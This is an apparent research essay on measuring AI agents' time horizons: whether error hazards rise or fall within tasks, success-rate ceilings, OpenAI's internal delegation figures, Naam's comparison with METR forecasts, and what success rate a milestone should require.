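Zhao applied the method to METR's public data for 20 models on TH1.1 and 33 on TH1.0, using tasks that a model had attempted at least twice. None of the 95 percent intervals for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so Zhao did not detect a falling hazard in any model, though this doesn't rule one out.

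For the strongest models, those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits, many intervals lay entirely below 1. The table gives estimates from pairs of runs that METR launched in different batches, because a fault shared by a whole batch would make its runs agree, and that agreement would look like a rising hazard.

| Model | 1/k on TH1.0 (95% interval) | 1/k on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
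| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | |
| Claude 4 Opus | | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

Results for all five of the strongest models in TH1.0 point to a rising hazard. In TH1.1, only five of the ten models had enough runs in different batches, and results for three of those five point to a rising hazard. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 falls just short of doing so. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.29 to 0.93, and nine of the ten TH1.1 models had intervals below 1.

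The TH1.1 result depends on where the human times come from. Zhao separately analyzed the tasks that METR had timed people on and the tasks whose times experts had estimated. No interval lay entirely below 1 in either group, out of ten for the timed tasks and six available for the estimated ones. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the median 1/k across all eligible models also rose, from 0.66 on the full suite to 0.78 on the timed tasks and 0.98 on the estimated ones, though the last figure covers fewer models.

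Both parts of the suite look closer to a constant hazard than the whole does, which is odd. This may be because the long tasks in TH1.1 mostly have estimated times, while the shorter ones mostly have measured times. The full curve then compares different kinds of task at different lengths, which can distort the shift in either direction. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but does not choose between them. On TH1.0, three of the five intervals stayed below 1 when only timed tasks were included.

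### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Researchers cannot test this with METR's data because no task in the suite appears at two lengths.

Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than linearly with human time. The extra difficulty could be there from the first minute. For example, an agent might never make a random error but be unable to do certain tasks at all. Every run of a given task would then have the same result, so the two-run curve would coincide with the one-run curve, and the method would give an infinite k even though no errors had built up during any task. Since repeated runs of METR's tasks usually have the same result, a lack of ability on particular tasks could account for much of what looks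 like a rising hazard.

The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent after accounting for its difficulty. For the strongest TH1.0 models, the leftover correlation between runs would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77 to bring the estimates back to a constant hazard. For the strongest TH1.1 models, 0.26 would be enough in the most fragile case. Comparing different batches protects against faults within a batch, but not against a cause that affects every batch.

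Short and long tasks must have the same spread of difficulty, and the kinds of task must not change with length in a way that affects the estimate. In two of Zhao's artificial examples, a changing mix of tasks made a true 1/k of 0.5 appear to be 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other. METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun or exclude must also be unrelated to the results. If METR reran long, hard tasks more often, a constant hazard could look like a falling one.

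Zhao's conclusions about whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks assume that the pooled success curve is log-logistic, but not that the hazard follows a Weibull curve. An attempt to drop the log-logistic assumption gave intervals too wide to be useful. Random errors in the human times probably make 1/k too large, so correcting them would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. The noise correction that Barry had used for METR lowered the median for the strongest models from 0.52 to 0.43 on TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 on TH1.0. But this correction goes too far if the true times are scattered around METR's figures, rather than the figures around the true times.

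Zhao's argument that success curves cannot show a falling hazard is solid. The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker, and it gives even less support to the claim that agents' errors compound.

### Experiments that score every step

Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by giving a model a task made of identical steps and checking each one. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have about a 50 percent chance of getting through 69 turns.

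Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, both because the record of earlier turns grew longer and because it contained the models' own mistakes. When the researchers replaced all earlier answers with correct ones, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. But models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, so only their own mistakes made them less accurate. Only the effect of the longer record raises the hazard in the strict sense, because the effect of mistakes starts after the first error.

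The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering may have avoided the second problem because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Showing models without reasoning only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only on tasks where the older turns don't matter. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result implies an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 per step.

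It is harder to establish whether agents on realistic tasks make more errors because of their earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). They had no successful runs for comparison, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it cannot do the task.

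Later evidence from repeated runs deals with that objection better. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that compared runs by the same model on the same task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Departures aren't necessarily fatal errors, so the analysis doesn't measure the hazard of failure directly.

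Wang and colleagues also found a version of the mixing problem in systems that try to predict failure from the early part of a run. Nearly all the comparisons behind the published accuracy figures are between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions are little better than chance, because the systems had mostly learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard at each step of a task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and scored the four operations separately.

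The three parts behaved differently. On the first machine, the hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049, although a modest rise is possible. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps.

Most of the rise came from the questions getting harder. The model often missed codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and these could come up only late in the run. Its miss rate did not increase for codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also began to report new codes as repeats, once in the first 200 steps across all 20 runs and 39 times in the later steps. An agent on a real project may also fail more often at late steps because they depend on more of what came before, even if it does not become more careless with time.

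Serval's results also suggest that whether the hazard rises or falls during a task depends on the model. The hazard for repeated codes after step 173 was 0.013 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0005 for Qwen3-32B. When errors of any kind are counted, Qwen3-32B failed within 25 steps in five of its 20 runs and never failed in six. Its risk was high early and lower later, as in Ord's reading, though 20 runs are too few to be confident of this.

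*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. The models had to move every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would with a constant error rate per step. It stayed high for short strings, then collapsed at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps.

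They described this collapse with the formula

success rate = exp(−b × N × a^(N−1))

where N is the number of steps, b is the basic error rate and a is the factor by which each extra step raises it. Their fitted values of a were between 1.003 and 1.10. With an a of 1.05 and a b of 0.001, for example, a model gets 95 percent of 20-step problems right, 76 percent of 40-step problems and 2 percent of 80-step problems. If the error rate stayed at b however long the problem was, the model would still get 92 percent of the 80-step ones right. A Weibull curve with a rising hazard fitted even better in most cases, so the data don't favour this particular formula.

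Mixing can't explain the collapse, since it makes the pooled hazard fall. But Hou and colleagues scored only whether the whole answer was right, so their results show that models make more errors per step on longer problems, but not that the errors come late. A model might be less accurate from the first letter whenever the string is long, which is the prefix problem again.

Together, these experiments make it less plausible that the hazard falls as a task proceeds, at least for repetitive work. They provide less evidence about an agent such as Claude Opus 4.6, which can run its program, see that it fails and repair it.

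### The experiment that would decide

In an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argued that the rival models are compatible. According to Zhao, he sees a constant hazard, a rising error rate per step and a log-logistic curve as descriptions of different levels of the same data. Errors can become more frequent from step to step while the hazard for a whole task stays roughly constant, because the agent repairs some of the errors. A suite of such tasks with different hazards can produce METR's log-logistic curve.

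Mahendrakar also argued that the growth of the 50 percent horizon hardly depends on which account is right, but that every forecast at high reliability does. For tasks picked at random, the pooled curve matters, regardless of what happens within each task. The hazard within a task matters to someone who wants to divide a particular job into pieces that an agent will almost never get wrong. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a 12-hour task. If the hazard is constant, it has a 99 percent chance of getting through the first 10 minutes without failing. That stretch lengthens to about an hour and a half if k is 2 and shrinks to about half a minute if k is 0.59.

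Mahendrakar recommends publishing the success rate on each task from repeated attempts. This would show how much tasks differ, but each task would still have only one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly. An eight-hour task might have versions that end after the first one, two and four hours of work, each with its own test. If an agent passes the one-hour version 90 percent of the time, the three kinds of hazard predict very different results for the others:

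| Version of the task | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 81% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 43% | 0.1% |

Twenty runs of the four-hour version would produce about 13 passes with a constant hazard and four with a rising one, so one task could be enough to distinguish them. A falling hazard would produce about 16 passes, which is too close to 13 to distinguish without many more runs or tasks. Researchers could also plant errors partway through a run, as Sinha and colleagues did, and see how often the agent repairs them.

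Choosing where to end each shorter version of the task would be the hard part. A program built in stages has natural stopping points, but someone who has spent four hours looking for a bug may have produced nothing that can be tested. Telling the agent what it should have finished by the halfway point would also give it part of the plan, which could make the shorter versions easier than the opening hours of the full task.

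## Separating out failures that do not depend on task length

An agent can fail a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one if a password is missing, the instructions are unclear, a test rejects correct work, or the agent is bad at that kind of work. The constant-hazard, Weibull and log-logistic curves do not account for such failures, because all three approach 100 percent success as tasks get shorter.

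### A ceiling on the success rate

The simplest correction is to suppose that a fixed share of tasks, c, is free of these obstacles at every length, and that the agent always fails the rest. If the hazard is constant on the tasks it can do, its success curve is

S(t) = c × 2^(−t/T)

where T is the half-life on those tasks. The success rate never rises above c, so c acts as a ceiling. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives

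T_p = T × log2(c/p)

Without obstacles, c is 1 and T80 is 0.32T. If a tenth of the tasks are hopeless, c is 0.9 and T80 drops to 0.17T, just over half as long, while T50 drops only from T to 0.85T. The table gives the horizons for a half-life of 12 hours.

| Ceiling c | T50 | T80 | T50 / T80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 11 hours 7 minutes | 2 hours 59 minutes | 3.7 |
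| 0.9 | 10 hours 11 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes | 5.0 |
| 0.85 | 9 hours 11 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 8.8 |
| 0.81 | 8 hours 21 minutes | 13 minutes | 39 |
| 0.8 | 8 hours 8 minutes | none | |

Once c is 0.8 or lower, the agent has no 80 percent horizon, however short the tasks.

A ceiling is an extreme case of mixing easy and hard tasks, so it can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. With c = 0.9, a Weibull curve through the two horizons has a κ of 0.71.

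For Claude Opus 4.6, a success-rate ceiling of 84 percent would produce the measured ratio of 10.3 between T50 and T80. But the model would then fail about one in six of the shortest tasks, while on METR's curve it fails only 2 percent of one-minute tasks. When Barry tried a ceiling on METR's data, he set it at 99.5 percent. A low ceiling is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between T50 and T80 on METR's suite. It is more plausible for everyday work, where nobody checks in advance that each request is clear and possible.

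### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, covers how its researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these estimates from it for delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
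| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In a September post in the same series, OpenAI explained how it had judged an earlier set of results. An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure. The time a person would need for each task was estimated rather than timed. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcomes were unknown or uncertain, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain cases could distort the success rate considerably. If the classifier couldn't classify 20 of every 100 tasks and agents succeeded on 46 percent of the others, the true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent.

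These figures are also stricter than METR's because they require that nobody steps in. METR lets a struggling agent continue, whereas a researcher may correct it after five minutes, so nobody learns whether it would have recovered. OpenAI wrote in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent of tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of all successes, so agents finished more than 70 percent of tasks in total, with or without help.

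Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Length may explain some of the difference, since checking on a training run is often a short job. But a weakness at one kind of work could well cause failures even on short tasks.

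Differences this large make the overall success rate sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. An agent with those two success rates would average 52 percent on an even mix of the two kinds of work, and 65.5 percent if three quarters of the tasks were checks. The Rundown AI warns that the mix changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. The change could also have hidden some progress. OpenAI's September post describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, and such tasks are probably harder even than others in the same band of human completion time.

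### Two curves through the same results

Two success rates are enough to calculate c and T if the ceiling model is right. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so c is the square of the shorter band's success rate divided by the longer band's. For October that is 0.46²/0.35, or 0.60. If the typical task lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, T is about 7 hours. The March figures give a c of 0.41 and a T of about 3.5 hours.

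On this reading, agents in October failed two in five tasks for reasons unrelated to length, so they had no 80 percent horizon. But a log-logistic curve with no ceiling passes through the same two points. Its slope is 0.66, not far from the 0.59 that METR's data gave for Claude Opus 4.6. The two curves predict similar success rates for tasks of a few hours but different rates for short tasks.

| Estimated human time | Constant hazard with c = 0.60 | Log-logistic, no ceiling |
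|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 59% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 63% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 35% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 6% | 17% |

T50 is about two hours on both curves. T80 is 16 minutes on the log-logistic curve, but changing the 35 percent figure by two percentage points in either direction moves T80 to 10 or 24 minutes.

The last row is relevant to OpenAI's claim in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither curve suggests that agents finish many three-day tasks alone. That doesn't contradict the announcement, which allowed for human direction and specified no success rate.

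### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal results with forecasts based on METR's measurements. He argued that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of tasks that agents can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing.

For his main comparison, Naam estimates the models' METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of using horizons METR measured. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Some models have both an ECI score and a measured METR horizon, so a forecaster can use them to convert another model's ECI score into the horizon METR would probably find. Naam divides the converted horizon by the 80 percent horizon he estimates from a company's data on its own work. He also makes the comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI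 speeds up its own development.

| Forecast 80 percent horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best models on 1 September 2026, converted from ECI (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons follow from the last row. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons in the first row, the converted horizons there are 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

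OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes from the log-logistic curve, so it is a reasonable reading of the data if there is no low ceiling. The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google released in October 2026. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

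### Replies to Naam

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that ECI may not be the ideal measure. A model can raise its ECI score by improving on short questions but not on long tasks, and converting that score to a time horizon would then overstate the model's horizon.

But a calculation without ECI gives multiples similar to 33 and 41. If the week-long tasks reported from METR's November update mean a T50 of 40 hours, T80 is seven or eight hours. That is 35 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and about 50 times Google's 9 minutes.

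The 26.7-hour figure is harder to defend. If T50 is 5.2 times T80, as in Barry's common-slope fit, it would imply a T50 of about 139 hours, more than three times the 40 hours. The multiples of 133 and 177 therefore probably reflect the extrapolation as much as real work.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. If so, an OpenAI or Google agent might lag behind an Anthropic one, which would affect the comparison with the best models of September. It matters much less for 33 and 41, where Naam matched the forecast to the models the companies were using.

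Naam used little data from Anthropic because, he says, it hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work under supervision, and the percentage is weighted by human time. It can't be converted into a time horizon because it leaves out how often Claude tried and failed.

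The remaining objection, and the argument for a ceiling, is that some tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers normally try to make sure that a capable person could solve every task, but researchers may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to get a result that the experiment doesn't support. An expert would also fail at these tasks, so counting them against the agent makes the internal horizon too short for a comparison with METR's.

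Naam himself blames the messiness of real work, and thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. METR's November update supports him on this point. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer, but a good choice of research direction may take months to confirm.

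### How much of the gap a ceiling could explain

A ceiling on the success rate could by itself produce a gap of any size between 80 percent horizons. If agents have a constant hazard and a T80 of 6.6 hours on tasks without obstacles, a ceiling of 0.805 would shorten that horizon by a factor of 33, and a ceiling of 0.801 by a factor of more than 100. A ratio of 33 or 133 between 80 percent horizons is therefore weak evidence about how much worse agents are at real work.

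The ceiling alone cannot explain the results for longer tasks. With the ceiling at 0.805 and nothing else changed, agents would finish 73 percent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and 67 percent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. They actually finished 46 and 35 percent.

A smaller share of hopeless tasks would explain less of Naam's factor of 33. If a tenth of the tasks were hopeless and a log-logistic curve described the rest, the October results would give a T80 of about 10 minutes. Removing the hopeless tasks would raise it to 26 minutes, a factor of 2.6.

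If the ceiling c is 0.60, OpenAI's agents would have no 80 percent horizon, so the comparison has to be between half-lives. A T80 of 6.6 hours without a ceiling corresponds to a half-life of about 20 hours, against 7 hours in the October data, which would leave only a threefold gap. But c can be as low as 0.60 only if Naam got his 12 minutes by extending a curve from longer tasks. If he read the figure from results on short tasks, the agents did reach 80 percent and c must be higher.

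How each side measures human time could explain much of the rest. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on fixes to METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a task that METR would record as ten hours might count as one or two hours at OpenAI. Multiplying this difference by the factor of 2.6 from a ceiling of 0.9 would give a gap of 13 to 47, a range that includes both 33 and 41. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the 5 to 18 range comes from very few tasks and the 0.9 ceiling is an assumption.

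Failures unrelated to length probably explain a factor of two or three of the gap at 80 percent success. They would explain most of it only if agents fail a large share of very short requests. At 50 percent success, the gap is smaller even before accounting for these failures. A T50 of 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 to 20 times the two hours that both curves give for OpenAI.

A ceiling does less to support Naam's claim that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The log-logistic curves for March and October show something similar, with T50 rising from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes while T80 rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. But if c stays fixed, T80 is a constant fraction of T and grows just as fast. T80 grows more slowly than T only if c falls. If c dropped from 0.85 to 0.83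 while T doubled, T80 would rise by only about 20 percent. Researchers could easily cause a drop of that size by delegating more ambitious tasks, and the internal horizon would then appear to stall while the agents improved.

Success rates on the shortest tasks would largely show how many failures are unrelated to task length. OpenAI groups tasks by estimated human time, and the most useful figure would be the unassisted success rate on tasks of 15 minutes or less. A rate near 60 percent would mean that most failures have little to do with length, while a rate above 90 percent would mean that any ceiling on success at all lengths is also above 90 percent. The short tasks need to cover the same kinds of work as the longer ones, because a group made up mostly of checks on training runs would have a high success rate due to the type of work.

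A company could also give a sample of the requests that agents failed to researchers who know the project. If the researchers can't complete a request either, it lowers the maximum success rate for people as well as for agents. If they complete it easily, the agent lacked a skill or some information, and the company could check the estimate of human time against the time they took.

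## Choosing the success rate a milestone should require

How often an agent needs to succeed depends on how much harm its failures do. A programmer who can test the result in a minute loses little when an agent gets a job wrong, but a bank that lets an agent send payments unchecked could lose a lot. A milestone such as "AI can do month-long tasks" covers both kinds of work. In its January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR warned that a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task.

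### Two rules for delegating

Suppose a task costs a person one unit of time and an agent completes it with probability p. The person delegates it, spends a fraction c of a unit checking the result, and does the task personally if the agent has failed. The expected cost is c + (1 − p). This is less than 1, the cost of doing the task without the agent, when

p > c

One of METR's tasks, which takes a person eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. If testing and timing the new version takes half an hour, c is about 6 percent. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task, so delegating would take about four hours of the person's time on average instead of eight.

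The threshold can be very low when checking is quick. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 17 percent chance of completing a month-long task, so delegating one would save time on average if checking the result took less than 28 hours. On the common-slope curve, the chance is about 7 percent and the limit is about 12 hours.

The other rule is for work that nobody checks. If a failure costs L units, including the damage and the work of putting it right, the expected cost of delegating is (1 − p)L. This is less than 1 when

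p > 1 − 1/L

For example, an engineer might need a day to move a company's customer records to a new database, but 100 days to trace and repair an unnoticed error. Then L is 100, and the agent needs a success rate above 99 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reaches that rate only on tasks of a couple of minutes or less. A success rate of 80 percent is enough if L is below 5, and 50 percent if L is below 2.

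Both rules ignore the agent's running cost. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates from METR's first results that agents were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. If an agent costs a tenth as much as the person, the first threshold rises from c to c + 0.1.

Many real checks miss some failures. Suppose a check of the database move costs a tenth as much as the task and misses one failure in ten. If each missed failure costs 100 units and each caught failure costs 1, a failure costs 10.9 units on average. The agent then needs a success rate of about 92 percent, compared with 10 percent for a perfect check at the same cost.

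These thresholds are break-even points. Under the first rule, delegating a task saves p − c of the work, which is almost nothing when p is just above c. METR also expects the remaining failures to become more complex as agents improve, so halving the number of times a person has to step in would reduce that person's work by less than half.

### When retries help

If checking is cheap, a person can discard a failed attempt and let the agent try again. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

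1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 50 percent success rate on a task has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and just over a 99 percent chance in seven. This is the best argument for taking 50 percent horizons seriously, but it requires that the attempts be independent and that a reliable check can identify a successful one.

Suppose the check wrongly accepts a tenth of failed attempts, and the person keeps retrying until it accepts one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the accepted result is correct with probability p / (p + 0.1(1 − p)), which is 91 percent when p is 50 percent but only 53 percent when p is 10 percent. More attempts can't raise these figures. Automatic tests are probably not a fully reliable check even for software, since METR found that agents do substantially worse when graded holistically than when graded by tests.

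Attempts at the same task aren't independent either. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Retries could help with the ten it solved only sometimes, but probably not with the five it never solved.

A person can also use the first rule to decide when to stop retrying. If an agent's mix of tasks it always, sometimes and never solves is similar to GPT-5's, its next attempt has about a 17 percent chance of success after one failure and 10 percent after two. If checking an attempt takes a tenth as much work as doing the task, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third only breaks even.

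### Fifty, 80 or 99 percent

A 50 percent success rate is the easiest to establish. An agent whose true rate is 50 percent passes five different tasks in a row only 3 percent of the time, so five straight successes are good evidence of a higher rate. The table gives the number of straight successes needed for 95 percent confidence, and the total time people would need to do that many month-long tasks once each.

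| Success rate to establish | Straight successes on unrelated tasks | Human time for month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 835 hours |
| 80% | 14 | 2,338 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 49,933 hours |

These are minimums, because an agent that only just exceeds the required rate will fail some tasks and need a larger sample. For a 99 percent success rate, METR gives a similar figure of about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Human attempts in its first study took 2,529 hours in total. Timing people on 299 month-long tasks would take about 20 times as long, so nobody is likely to test a month-long milestone at 99 percent directly.

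Another weakness of the 80 percent horizon is that the published figure can fall when an agent improves on tasks it usually fails, even if the agent does no worse on easier tasks. This can happen because METR's curve has only two parameters. One of the researchers behind the measure called the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought".

A low success rate also suits a milestone meant as a warning. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even with a 50 percent success rate, would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. A milestone set at 99 percent would come too late, because someone who wants to misuse such a system may be able to try many times.

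For ordinary delegation, 80 percent is closer to what people want. If checking the result takes a tenth as much work as doing the task, delegating saves 40 percent of the work when the success rate is 50 percent, and 70 percent when it is 80 percent. The exact threshold is arbitrary, though, and the main practical advantage of 80 percent over 75 or 85 is that METR publishes results for it.

Lifland and Jurkovic give a more detailed argument for 80 percent. They were forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. They thought a success rate somewhat below 50 percent would be enough if the system's skills were as well-rounded as people's. METR's human times are typical times for people who succeed, so even an equally skilled person would often need longer.

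Current AI systems have uneven skills. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a system with a 40 percent success rate would reach only 45 to 50 percent if it had ten times as long, because extra time doesn't help with tasks it can't do at all. For such a system, they might require a success rate above 90 percent. They chose 80 percent because they expected a superhuman coder to be more well-rounded than current systems, and because METR reports results at that threshold. They called the choice highly uncertain.

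A milestone should require a higher success rate when failures are expensive and hard to notice. METR says that some such tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Under the second rule, a 98 percent threshold means that a failure costs about 50 times as much as the task.

Dividing a large project into parts can have the same effect. Cotra suggests that if long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can "consistently" do 80-hour tasks should be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. A working year of 2,000 hours contains 25 such tasks. If every task has to succeed and nobody checks them, an agent with a 99 percent success rate on each task completes the project 78 percent of the time, and an agent with an 80 percent success rate completes it 0.4 percent of the time. "Consistently" must therefore mean something close to 99 percent,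 unless people or other agents check the parts. Cotra also doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

Even a measured success rate of 99 percent might not be enough for the most sensitive work. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, so an agent can often correct one and still pass. An agent that sends money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back, so its success rate on that kind of work could be lower than on METR's tasks of the same length.

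### Comparing agents with people

METR's success curve for people puts the 50 percent horizon at only about an hour and a half and the success rate on 12-hour tasks at about 25 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives success rates of 22 percent at 16 hours and about 3 percent at one month. The 3 percent figure seems to count a month as 720 clock hours, because the curve gives about 7 percent at 167 hours, which is METR's figure for the working hours in a month.

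By these numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 already beats people on long tasks, succeeding on 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and an extrapolated 17 percent of month-long ones. But METR thinks the human figures are artificially low. It paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so it would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours.

METR paid the contractors bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than others. It wanted successful attempts that it could time, and the bonuses gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The contractors were also new to each project.

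METR made sure someone had completed every task in its first suite at least once, though often that person was on its own staff. The 50 percent rate at an hour and a half therefore describes a single paid attempt by one contractor, not how often a company would get the work done if it could choose the right person, give them more time, or pass the job to a colleague.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate at each task length as the standard, instead of a fixed 50 or 80 percent. An agent's horizon is the longest task on which it is more reliable than people. For GPT-5, this was 4.5 hours, about twice its T50. The argument for this measure is that a fixed rate may be higher than people can achieve. If experts complete only 7 percent of month-long tasks, an AI system could match them at every task length and still miss a milestone set at 50 percent.

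The task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one depends heavily on weak human data. Claude Opus 4.5's curve is almost parallel to the human curve, so they cross only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the author warns against taking this figure literally. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The measure isn't usable until someone collects better human data.

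The second delegation rule can take human failures into account. If a person succeeds with probability h, doing the task without the agent costs 1 + (1 − h)L, and delegating is better when

p > h − 1/L

In the database example, the agent's threshold falls from 99 to 94 percent if the alternative is an engineer who gets the move right 95 percent of the time. So there is no general reason to require a higher success rate from an agent than from the person it would replace, as long as their failures do equal damage and are equally easy to notice.

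An agent's failures may be harder to notice than a human contractor's. A contractor who gives up on a task usually says so, and the employer can find someone else. An agent that hands in plausible but wrong work can do much more damage, in which case it needs a higher success rate than the contractor. A fair comparison would be with people who do such work for a living, under normal working conditions, but METR's data don't provide that.

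### Success rates in published milestones

Kwa and colleagues used the 50 percent horizon in their forecast of month-long tasks. They chose a month partly because of Ngo's idea of a one-month AGI, and partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Neither reason determines what success rate to require. Fifty percent may be too low for the comparison with employees, because a new employee who produced nothing useful in half of all months might not keep the job.

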